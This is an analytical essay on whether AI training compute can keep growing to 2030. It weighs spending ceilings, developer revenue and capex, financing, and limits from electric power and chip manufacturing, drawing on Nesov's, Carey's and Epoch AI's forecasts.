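More money can't make the signals faster, but developers can process more data between updates. For the amount of data per update it assumed, Epoch AI put the limit at about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, more than 100,000 times Grok 4's training compute. So a limit can be fixed and still be too high to matter by 2030.

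### Paying more for a small input

A project can often survive a very large increase in the price of one input. Marshall's example was a strike by plasterers. Builders could afford to pay them much more, because plasterers' wages were only a small part of the cost of a house. If an input makes up a share s of total cost and its price becomes k times as high, total cost rises by:

s × (k − 1)

For an input that makes up 2% of the cost, a fivefold price increase adds only 8%.

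Marshall gave four conditions under which a shortage can make an input's price rise steeply. The input must be hard to replace, it must be a small part of total cost, customers must be willing to pay much more for the final product, and suppliers of the other inputs must lower their prices when work stops. In his example of a shortage of plasterers, the most that builders can offer them is the price of the house minus the cost of everything else, so builders can offer more if bricklayers with no other jobs accept less.

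For AI developers, a delay often costs more than paying extra for scarce equipment. Suppose a data center costs $50 billion, including $30 billion for chips and $1 billion for transformers, and the transformers arrive a year late. The chips sit idle for that year, and by its end newer chips offer 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. The older chips lose about a quarter of their value, or $8 billion, and the developer also loses a year's revenue. Paying $9 billion to get the transformers on time would be worth it. A developer that saw the delay coming could order the chips later, and would then weigh the higher transformer price against only the lost revenue.

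The same reasoning works less well for larger inputs, or when many small ones become scarce together. If ten inputs each make up 2% of the cost and all become five times as expensive, the project costs 80% more. Electricity is a larger input than transformers, and Axios' *When (any) price is right* (2026) warns that power shortages could raise prices enough to make power a larger share of technology companies' costs.

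Paying more also fails when no extra supply can arrive in time. If transformer factories have sold their output through 2029 and new factories take four years to build, higher bids in 2026 determine who gets the transformers but not how many there are. Developers can then only wait, find a substitute or buy transformers that would have gone to someone else.

### Headroom and one-time gains

Headroom is the factor by which a quantity can still grow before it meets its limit. If AI chips use 5% of the capacity of a group of factories, the headroom is 20. The limit may also be growing, so the time left is:

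years left = ln(headroom) ÷ ln(yearly growth in use ÷ yearly growth in the limit)

Suppose AI uses 5% of the factories' capacity, and its use doubles every year while total capacity grows 10% a year. AI would then use all of the capacity in ln 20 ÷ ln(2 ÷ 1.1), or about five years.

| Year | Total capacity | Used for AI | AI's share | Growth in AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 | 5% | – |
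| 1 | 110 | 10 | 9% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 121 | 20 | 17% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 133 | 40 | 30% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 146 | 80 | 55% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 161 | 160 | 99% | 2.0 |
| 6 | 177 | 177 | 100% | 1.1 |

Most of the growth in this example is a one-time gain from using up slack, and only the share column shows that it will end. An analyst who fitted a trend to the first five years of the growth column would predict another doubling in the sixth, but AI use would grow by only about a tenth. Real growth would probably slow more gradually, because other customers would bid to keep their part of the output.

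These round numbers are plausible. Epoch AI estimated that the two million H100 chips expected in 2024 would use about 5% of the capacity of one generation of factories at TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. It projected that output of AI chips would grow 30% to 100% a year, and output of the most advanced silicon wafers only 5% to 20%. Production of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, was also growing largely because manufacturers were moving capacity from ordinary memory.

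A one-time gain in compute per dollar delays a slowdown by ln(gain) ÷ ln(yearly growth) years. In the comments on Nesov's post, one reader expected Nvidia's profit margins mostly to disappear. Nesov replied that avoidable margins were at most about 60% of the cost of training hardware, so removing them would let the same money buy up to 2.5 times as much compute. That would delay a slowdown by eight months at fourfold yearly growth, or by almost three years at the 1.4-fold growth Nesov expected once spending stopped rising.

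Nesov was wary of calling any gain in chip technology "one-time", because he thought Moore's law was probably made up of many such gains, with different people aware of different ones. This is a good reason not to declare a long trend over just because its known sources are running out. It has less force against a limit on a share, because AI can never use more than 100% of a factory's output, even if engineers find a new way to speed up chips.

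### Hard cases

Some limits are elastic for a single buyer but fixed for all buyers combined. A developer facing a four-year wait for transformers may be able to pay another customer for an earlier place, but that customer then has to wait longer. The market research firm TrendForce points out that when many companies buy transformers and gas turbines at the same time, they can push up equipment costs and affect other utilities' expansion plans. Forecasters should therefore treat such a queue as elastic when predicting the largest training run, provided the developer can outbid others, but as fixed until manufacturers expand when predicting the world's compute stock.

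Permits are harder to classify, because an official's decision does not depend on how much the applicant will pay. In 2024, Amazon had a contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its data center in Pennsylvania. Two utilities tried to limit Amazon to 300 megawatts, arguing that the arrangement avoided shared grid costs. A higher offer to the plant would not have addressed their complaint.

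Governments can still change the rules. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, treats slow grid-connection studies as a problem for regulators. It proposes that the federal energy regulator tie the costs that grid operators can recover to measurable reductions in study times. Higher prices do not loosen a limit of this kind. A political decision could change it quickly, or it could stay in place for a decade, so a forecaster who relies on it is making a political forecast. Developers may also be able to avoid the permit by building elsewhere or generating their own power.

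A third difficulty arises when AI companies outbid another industry. Apple used about 90% of the output of TSMC's newest generation of factories in 2023, and Epoch AI thought Nvidia might be able to outbid Apple and Qualcomm because AI chips are so profitable. That would end a shortage for AI without new factories, so the limit would at first look elastic. But the extra supply is a one-time gain. If AI chips already take half of the output, outbidding every other customer only doubles the supply, which would support fourfold annual growth for six months.

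Epoch AI also calculated an upper bound by assuming that TSMC devoted all its advanced factories to AI chips from 2024 to 2030. This raised the potential compute about tenfold, equivalent to about 20 months of growth at fourfold a year.

### Does time turn every limit into a budget?

One could object that the distinction disappears given enough time. Companies can build factories, the machines that go into them, and power lines, so an apparent supply limit only reflects an earlier decision not to spend the money. On this view, anyone who forecasts a limit from supply is making Carey's mistake in a less obvious way.

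The objection is largely right about productive capacity over several decades. But Marshall noticed that for supply to adjust completely, producers need time to expand their own plants, the plants that make their equipment, and so on down the chain. He concluded that this would require a stationary economy in which people could anticipate needs indefinitely far ahead.

A forecast for 2030 covers a much shorter period, because a developer that wants to finish a training run that year needs most of the chips by early 2030, a little over three years from October 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, builders can finish a gigawatt-scale data center in two years or less, so developers can still order one in 2027 and have it in time, which makes this limit elastic for 2030. A transmission line that takes ten years will be ready only if work on it began by about 2020, so that limit is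 fixed.

The objection does explain where many fixed limits come from. Suppliers are deciding now how much capacity to build for 2030, based on the sales they expect. If a factory takes three years to build and demand triples every year, its owner would have to plan for 27 times today's demand, which is a large risk if demand slows. A supplier that decides against it helps create a shortage three years later, when AI companies may have plenty of money but can no longer change the decision.

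Lead times can also shrink. A manufacturer may add shifts, and a developer may use several small generators that it can get sooner than one large turbine. Forecasters should therefore give a range of lead times and explain how far extra spending could shorten them. A long lead time usually delays growth without ending it, because growth can resume when the new capacity opens. It is therefore better evidence for a slowdown around 2030 than for a permanent stop.

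### Tests for a repeated error

These distinctions give five tests of whether a new forecast's reasoning supports its conclusion. A forecast can fail a test and still be true. Carey's would have failed the first, but he was right that OpenAI's growth rate would end.

1. Does the forecaster set the ceiling from past projects? Comparisons with the Manhattan Project or Apollo, like those of Carey and of Lohn and Musser, show what people once paid for other things. Expected revenue from AI is a better basis for a budget ceiling, and measured output and construction times are better for a limit on capacity.

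2. Does the forecaster ignore substitutes? The main ones should appear in the argument, with an estimate of how much each could supply by the date in question. Critics have the same obligation. Saying that developers will find another source of power is a weak reply unless that source could be large enough before 2030.

3. Does the forecaster ignore rising revenue? Lohn's cost estimates, for example, left out what customers would pay for a better model. If larger models earn more, developers can afford larger training runs. A forecast based on cost needs an estimate of revenue, or at least a condition like Nesov's.

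4. Does the forecaster infer the end of growth from the end of one rate? The forecast should give the rate that comes next and say whether it applies to the largest training run, one company's chips or the world's. Nesov expected the compute of frontier training systems to go from 3.55-fold yearly growth to 1.4-fold. His post put the next 2,000-fold increase at about 2050. After readers questioned his assumption of flat spending, he accepted that it might come around 2045. A critic can check and correct a forecast as specific as this.

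5. Does the forecaster state what would refute the claim? "Growth in compute is unsustainable" has no date and no threshold, so it can survive any amount of growth. "No developer will complete a training run above 10²⁸ FLOP before 2031" could turn out to be false, though a claim about the world's chip sales or data-center power would be easier to score.

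## Capital: whether spending can keep rising to 2030

Nesov's forecast is the closest modern counterpart to Carey's. Both depend on how long developers can keep paying more for the largest training run, and both predict that growth in compute will then fall back to the rate at which chips get cheaper. Nesov measures spending by the cost of a frontier training system, which includes the chips a developer can use together on one run and the buildings, networking and power equipment.

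### From $25 billion to $770 billion

*Slowdown After 2028* compares three systems. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In 2024, developers trained Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 on systems of about 100,000 H100s. For 2026, Nesov used OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, which he expected to hold 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. He extrapolated the last two rows of the table.

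| Year | Chips | Combined peak speed (FLOP per second) | Cost of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 | 1 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | – | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | – | – | $770 billion |

From 2022 to 2026, speed rises about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. Between the 2024 and 2026 systems, cost rises 2.35-fold a year, while the price of 10¹⁵ operations per second falls from about $45,000 to $22,000. Price-performance therefore improves about 1.4-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's long-run estimate.

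Nesov called a $140 billion system in 2028 "borderline plausible" and thought a $770 billion system in 2030 was probably impossible. Once spending stops rising, training compute grows only through better hardware, at 1.4-fold a year. Compute would have grown about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028. Growing another 2,000-fold at the slower rate would take ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4, or 22.6 years, which is how he arrived at 2050.

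All this assumes that AI does not achieve "a transformative commercial success" before the money runs out. Nesov did not say how much revenue would count. In the comments on the post, he said he did not particularly expect a future without such a success, but could not confidently rule it out.

The cost trend is his weakest input because it comes from only two systems, each with a range of possible costs. If the 2024 system cost $5 billion and the 2026 one $22 billion, cost grew 2.1-fold a year, and at that rate the 2030 system would cost about $430 billion. If they cost $4 billion and $28 billion, cost grew 2.65-fold a year and the 2030 system would cost $1.4 trillion. The three growth rates are also slightly inconsistent, since 2.35 × 1.4 is 3.3 rather than 3.55. The 3.55 figure includes 2022 to 2024, when compute grew faster.

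### Replies and a revision

Readers mostly questioned what would happen after 2028. Lower chip margins would give a one-time gain, as Nesov conceded, but would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Another reader reasoned from the supply of chips instead. If the chip area produced grew 1.3-fold each year and each unit of area became 1.2 times as fast each year, compute would grow 1.56-fold a year even after the AI boom had ended.

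Nesov reached nearly the same rate by extrapolating spending from the dot-com bubble. Its largest projects cost $19–26 billion in today's money, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If AI companies' yearly budgets also tripled by 2050, a system that absorbed two years of spending could cost $840 billion. Investment would then grow about 1.1-fold a year and compute about 1.55-fold, which brings the next 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. He thought a crash in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower base, was more likely than steady growth.

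Another objection was that the slowdown could be sharper than Nesov forecast. Chip companies fund research from their sales, so if spending on AI chips stops growing, the research that improves chips may stop growing too. The 1.4-fold gain that Nesov kept in his forecast would then shrink. He agreed that this would make the slowdown worse, but doubted that spending would stop growing completely, because wider adoption alone could increase it for years.

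Nesov later lowered his estimate for 2028. He now expected a training system to draw 2 gigawatts of power that year, rather than the 5 gigawatts needed to stay on trend. More construction and better hardware would bring the largest systems up to the level originally projected for 2028 by 2030. The 2,000-fold increase would therefore take eight years instead of six, with nearly all of the delay coming after 2026. Compute would grow about 13-fold from 2026 to 2030, or 1.9-fold a year.

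In this forecast, growth slows sooner but less abruptly than in the original, and the cost never gets near $770 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion. At that price, the 2-gigawatt system of 2028 would cost $76 billion and a 5-gigawatt system in 2030 would cost $190 billion. Nesov estimated that running 5 gigawatts for training would cost a company at least $50 billion a year, or $100 billion if it used another 5 gigawatts to serve customers. He expected spending to level off there between 2029 and 2031.

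### Comparison with the 2018 calculation

Carey and Nesov both divide a spending ceiling by a starting cost to estimate how long growth will take to reach the ceiling, but they use very different numbers.

| | Carey, 2018 | Nesov, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the cost covers | One experiment, with trial runs | Building one training system |
| Starting cost | $10 million | About $25 billion (2026) |
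| Time for the cost to rise tenfold | 1.1–1.4 years | 2.7 years |
| Ceiling | $20 billion (company) or $200 billion (US government) | Between $140 billion and $770 billion |
| Headroom | 2,000 or 20,000 | 6 to 31 |
| Time to the ceiling | 3.7–6.0 years | 2–4 years |
| Delay if the true ceiling is ten times higher | 1.1–1.4 years | 2.7 years |

(The times in Carey's column are his own, before any correction to his formula.)

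The last row follows from the growth in cost alone:

delay = ln(error in the ceiling) ÷ ln(yearly growth in cost)

If cost grows 2.35-fold a year, a tenfold error in the spending ceiling changes the date when growth stops by ln 10 ÷ ln 2.35, or 2.7 years. Carey could be wrong by a factor of ten about what companies would pay and still be nearly right about when they would stop. The same error would affect Nesov's date much more. If the real ceiling were $1.4 trillion instead of $140 billion, growth would last until late 2030 instead of 2028. The largest system would also be about 25 times as fast, because developers would have ten times the money and hardware that was 2.5 times better.

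So slower growth makes the new forecast harder to get right. The early forecasters could be certain that costs rising tenfold every year or so would soon exceed any budget, whatever they thought of AI. But when costs rise 2.35-fold a year, whether growth ends in 2028 or 2031 depends on how much money AI companies can earn and raise, which a forecaster has to estimate.

Nesov has the better starting figure. Carey's was partly guesswork, while Nesov could add up the prices of chips, servers and networking. Epoch AI's estimate of $35 billion for the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle is not far above his range for 2026. Spending is also close enough to his ceiling to reach it in only a few years, so his forecast needs less extrapolation.

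### What could justify a higher ceiling

Like Lohn and Musser, Carey based his spending ceilings on other large projects and budgets. Nesov based his $140 billion figure on what seemed plausible in 2025, when he thought the largest technology companies could afford about $80 billion a year.

His revised forecast used revenue instead. He reasoned that $40–80 billion a year would pay for 2 to 4 gigawatts for training and the same amount for serving customers. He thought it "very conservative" to assume that the leading AI company would earn $50 billion a year by 2030.

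Anthropic has already passed that level. Its revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to $68 billion a year, and $33.2 billion in the first nine months, roughly 13 times as much as a year earlier (Anews, *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut*, 2026). *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at over $40 billion a year in August, up from $13 billion twelve months before. Anthropic's figures are more reliable because it disclosed them to investors when it went public, although interim accounts are usually unaudited. The OpenAI figure is a run rate, which extrapolates recent revenue to a full year, and OpenAI has not published audited accounts.

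Nesov's numbers allow a rough estimate of the revenue the larger systems would need. At Epoch AI's price, a 5-gigawatt system would cost $190 billion to build, and Nesov put the yearly cost of using it at $50 billion or more, about a quarter of the up-front cost. Suppose that a developer spends as much on serving customers as on the training system, and that compute takes up 57% of its revenue, as it did at Anthropic in the first nine months of 2026.

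| Cost of the training system | Yearly cost of using it | Yearly cost of all compute | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $140 billion (2028) | $37 billion | $74 billion | about $130 billion a year |
| $770 billion (2030) | $200 billion | $400 billion | about $700 billion a year |

For the 2028 system, Anthropic would have to double its current revenue in two years, which seems achievable. For the 2030 system, revenue would have to grow tenfold in four years, or 1.8-fold a year. Anthropic has been growing much faster than that, but growth gets harder with size. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX together took in $645 billion in the third quarter. A single AI developer would need more than that each year.

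The estimate is sensitive to how a developer splits its compute between training and other uses. A developer that gave only a fifth to the training system would need 2.5 times as much revenue. Investors may also pay for capacity years before the revenue arrives, as they have done so far. Still, the estimate makes Nesov's condition more specific. An AI company with $700 billion in yearly revenue would surely count as a transformative commercial success, so the exception to his forecast would probably apply at about the time the $770 billion system was built.

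Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, of which $11.6 billion came in the second quarter, leaving $4.7 billion for the first. Revenue grew about 150% from the first quarter to the second and about 47% from the second to the third. Growth of 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year, but another slowdown of that size would bring Anthropic below the growth rate needed for the 2030 system.

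Weak demand does not seem to be the immediate obstacle to more spending. In a commentary in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that the number of tokens the world could serve was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. They cautioned that the two are hard to compare directly.

### What companies are spending

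According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), the four largest data-center operators together spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure, or capex, in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their spending plans for the full year have also risen since January. The table's last column gives free cash flow, the money left after capex, from Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* report.

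| Company | 2026 capex, as planned in January | As planned in October | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
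| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion | about −$26 billion |

The total is a little over 2% of US GDP, twice the share that Carey, going by the Manhattan Project, set as the most the US government would pay. But his limit was for a single experiment, so the total doesn't show that anyone has exceeded it. The four companies are building many data centers and will use most of them to serve customers. Some of the money also has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter. A $25 billion training system is about 3% of the four companies' capex for the year.

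Total capex still matters for the largest systems, because it shows how much a single company can finance. A $140 billion system in 2028 would now take less than eight months of Amazon's capex, so Nesov's figure for that year no longer looks borderline. Finance.ua also reports that SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI, plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centers in Tennessee, after $88 billion in 2026. Two years at the 2027 rate would total over $550 billion. Nesov's figure for 2030 is still very large, but it is no more than 1.4 times what one company could spend in two years if it carried out such a plan and put everything into one system.

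The companies have mostly given no numbers for 2027, though Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion for the four is likely, and LaC News24 reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.163 trillion for the large data-center operators. These estimates imply growth of 1.4- to 1.6-fold from the midpoint of this year's plans, compared with 1.84-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. They may be too low, since plans for 2026 rose by about $90 billion between January and October.

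The growth in spending fits well with the growth in computing power sold, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Spending that grows 1.84-fold a year, on chips whose performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year, would buy 2.5 times as much computing power each year. If spending grows only 1.4- to 1.6-fold in 2027, the same calculation gives 1.9- to 2.1-fold growth in the computing power bought. That would be slower, but still well above the 1.35-fold growth from better price-performance alone.

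### What the developers are spending

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so their spending on it is separate from the capex of the companies that build the data centers. That spending is growing faster than capex. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

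Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the same figure in court and compared it with $30 million in 2017, according to a Bloomberg headline listed in sentinel-dkg's *Major AI Compute Spending and Infrastructure Race*. That is 1,700-fold growth in nine years, or 2.3-fold a year. Nesov estimated that the cost of one training system grew at a similar rate, 2.35-fold a year, so his trend has a longer history than his two systems show. The roughly threefold rise from 2025 to 2026 is faster than OpenAI's average since 2017.

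These bills cover much more than training. Epoch AI, citing *The Information*, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on training models at $4.1 billion, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. The $4.1 billion includes experiments as well as final training runs.

In his revision, Nesov expected each leading company's spending to level off at about $100 billion a year for training and serving combined. At their current growth rates, OpenAI and Anthropic would both reach that amount during 2027, two to four years earlier than he expected. Anews reports that Anthropic alone has about $70 billion of computing commitments due within 12 months. Unless spending growth slows sharply very soon, a lack of money will not limit the largest systems to 2 gigawatts in 2028.

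But spending cannot keep growing threefold and fourfold a year until 2030. At those rates, Anthropic's yearly bill would pass $1 trillion around the end of 2028 and OpenAI's in early 2029. By 2030 the two would be paying about $14 trillion a year, nearly half of today's US GDP. Like Lohn and Musser's calculation in 2022, this one supports the conclusion that such growth will end, but it does not establish how fast spending will grow afterwards. If the developers' revenue then grows 1.8-fold a year, they keep spending the same share of it on compute, and hardware improves 1.4-fold a year, their compute would still grow about 2.5-fold a year.

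Total AI capex is growing less than twofold a year, so once OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the world's new capacity, their spending on compute can't keep tripling unless construction speeds up greatly. Epoch AI argues that a large acceleration in compute production would require dramatic economic changes, because AI capex is already near $1 trillion a year.

### Paying for more than the cash coming in

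Until recently, the large technology companies could pay for their data centers out of profits, but that is ending. Epoch AI calculated in June that the capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald found that free cash flow at the four companies he studied fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the following year. Bank of America's estimate for 2027 implies that capex will exceed operating cash flow by about $163 billion.

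This is a change from 2018, when the largest companies could easily have spent more on compute than they did. Further growth in spending now has to come from higher revenue, borrowing or selling shares. LaC News24 reports that the five companies issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and that Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of debt in 2027. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares and Meta is seeking $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

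On these figures, the companies can probably cover the gap in 2027, but later years look much harder. Suppose that after 2027, capex grows by half each year, while cash from operations, which would be about $1 trillion in 2027, grows by a fifth each year. By 2030, capex would be $3.9 trillion and operating cash $1.7 trillion. The companies would have to raise the remaining $2.2 trillion from outside that year, more than five times the borrowing that Goldman Sachs expects in 2027. If capex also grew by a fifth each year, the gap in 2030 would be about $280 billion.

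Investors have begun to object. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft lost about $900 billion in market value after reporting their third-quarter results. Alphabet's shares fell 13% in a day, though Business Standard attributes part of the fall to slower growth in its search business. Rising interest rates have made borrowing more expensive, and *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that other companies have delayed going public. It also cites a Reuters report that some investors had cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week.

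Yet Anthropic then carried out the largest stock offering in history. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that it sold more shares than planned, at $83 each, above its target range of $70 to $78. With private placements, the sale raised more than $107 billion, although the Nasdaq had fallen more than 11% since early October. So investors have become more selective, but they are still investing in AI. They marked down companies that were spending more than they took in, while paying a premium for a developer whose revenue was growing quickly.

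Anthropic's reported losses make its finances look worse than they are. It lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but Hindustan Times explains that $72.4 billion of this came from revaluing notes and similar instruments that investors can convert into shares. Accounting rules required Anthropic to record a loss on these instruments because its valuation had risen, though it had spent no cash. Its operating loss for the half-year was $693 million, and in the second quarter it made an operating profit of close to $1 billion.

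*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* warned that frontier AI companies were spending most of their capital, so any slowdown in fundraising would soon reduce their spending on AI. Anthropic no longer fits that description. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates from the company's prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Together with the proceeds of the share sale, that would cover more than three years of payments at $70 billion a year, the amount due in the next 12 months. In August, Epoch AI also used Anthropic as a case study and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

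The longer-term commitments are riskier. Anews puts them at $895 billion, almost four times the cash Anthropic would have after the sale, so most of the money has to come from future customers. If revenue falls short, the losses will spread to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell Anthropic computing power. They are building data centers partly because Anthropic has promised to rent them, and Anthropic can afford the rent partly because Amazon and Google have invested in it. Each company can therefore raise its spending quickly while the others do the same, but they may also all have to cut back at once.

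Nesov thought such a crash might leave the largest systems of 2031 with a third of the compute they would otherwise have had. A company like Google could survive, buy half-finished data centers from its failed competitors, and hire their researchers. At the 1.9-fold annual growth implied by his revised forecast, losing two-thirds of the compute would set the largest training runs back by about 20 months.

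## Electric power and chip manufacturing

Developers can probably pay for larger training runs at least through 2027, but they also need enough electricity and chips. In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated how much of each would be available in 2030, how much one developer could get for a single run, and how many operations that would allow. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If the largest run keeps growing fourfold a year, it will reach that size in late 2029.

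### Three estimates for 2030

| Limit | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |

Epoch AI also considered training data and communication delays, but expected power to run short first and chips second.

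Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a 2030 training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. An H100 draws 700 watts, or 1,700 watts with its share of networking, cooling and other equipment, so the whole system needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by then, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

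US data centers had a total capacity of about 40 gigawatts in 2024. Growth of 15% a year, in line with utilities' and analysts' forecasts, would bring this to 90 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch AI subtracted 60 gigawatts for other uses, which left 30 for AI, ten times as much as at the end of 2023. It guessed that the largest company would have a third of the AI capacity and could put 80% of its share into one training run. That comes to 8 gigawatts, with a range of 2 to 45 because each step is uncertain.

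A single site would have less power. Nearly 300 data centers in Northern Virginia shared about 5 gigawatts in 2024, and the region might have 10 by 2030. The chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility, said some places in the country could host a 1-gigawatt data center but a site for 5 gigawatts would be hard to find. Even with 5 gigawatts, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take over 300 days, longer than the nine-month maximum that Epoch AI considers worthwhile.

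*Trends in AI Supercomputers* instead extrapolates from past growth. From 2019 to 2025, the largest systems grew 1.6-fold a year in number of chips and 1.9-fold a year in cost, and their power needs doubled about every 13 months. The extrapolation starts from xAI's Colossus, which in March 2025 had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion and drew 300 megawatts. On these trends, the leading system of June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, and its buildings would cost another $90 billion. If the system ran at 40% of its peak speed for nine months, it could perform about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure.

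According to the paper, the chips and the money are attainable, since 2 million chips would be 1% to 27% of output in 2030, but the power is less certain. Nine gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, and no known industrial site uses even several gigawatts. A 2-gigawatt system in 2028 seemed likely to be feasible.

The third estimate, EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), comes from the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI. It asks how much power the largest run would need if training compute kept growing 4.2-fold a year. Better energy efficiency (1.33- to 1.52-fold a year) and longer runs (1.1- to 1.2-fold) both reduce the growth in power:

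slowest growth in power = 4.2 ÷ (1.52 × 1.2) = 2.3

fastest growth in power = 4.2 ÷ (1.33 × 1.1) = 2.9

EPRI estimates that the power needed for the largest training run grows by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year, after allowing for uncertainty about compute. At that rate, the largest run would need 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, up from around 100 megawatts in early 2025.

These estimates cover demand. EPRI did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power, and it was unsure whether a 10-gigawatt run would be feasible by 2030 even across several sites. Epoch AI repeats this warning in its summary, particularly for the upper end of the range. The three estimates also share data and people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

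Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of supply already seems low. Epoch AI used forecasts of actual growth as a stand-in for feasible growth, and acknowledged that this was conservative. On its central figures, the largest company would have 10 gigawatts for AI in 2030. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Other forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Some of this capacity may be outside the United States, and construction may fall behind schedule. But if OpenAI has 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, it will have passed the 2030 estimate three years early.

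### What electricity costs

A 1-gigawatt data center running at full power for a year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Epoch AI gives for data centers, the yearly bill is about $760 million. Building the data center costs about $38 billion, or $7.6 billion a year if the owner spreads the cost over five years. Electricity is then about 9% of the total yearly cost, leaving out interest and staff. If the price of electricity doubled, the total would rise by 9%, and if it rose fivefold, by 36%.

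A developer can also pay for its own power plant. In 2024, a gas plant cost about $900 per kilowatt to build, or $2,500 with carbon capture. At those prices, a plant for a 1-gigawatt data center would cost $0.9–2.5 billion, or 2–7% of the cost of the data center. If prices have since tripled, the plant would still cost at most a fifth as much as the data center.

Epoch AI's own estimate was higher because it compared the cost of power with the price of the chips alone. Building and running gas plants with carbon capture would add about 20% to a developer's spending on chips. Epoch expected this figure to reach 40% by 2030, when a dollar would buy eight times as much computing speed but a watt would support only four times as much, so each dollar of chips would need twice the power.

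That doubling now looks doubtful. EPRI found that the energy efficiency of leading chips was improving by about 40% a year and their price-performance by 30%, which would keep the power needed per dollar of chips roughly constant. A broader set of chips improved in efficiency by only 26% a year, and at that rate power per dollar would rise by about a fifth in six years. In either case, electricity would still cost so little relative to chips that developers could afford to pay far more for it.

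### What more money can and cannot speed up

The United States has built gas plants quickly before, adding a net 250 gigawatts of capacity between 2000 and 2010, or 25 gigawatts a year. Epoch AI thought a developer could get much more power than utilities were planning if it paid for new power stations and ordered them three to five years ahead. A developer ordering in late 2026 would therefore get the power between late 2029 and late 2031.

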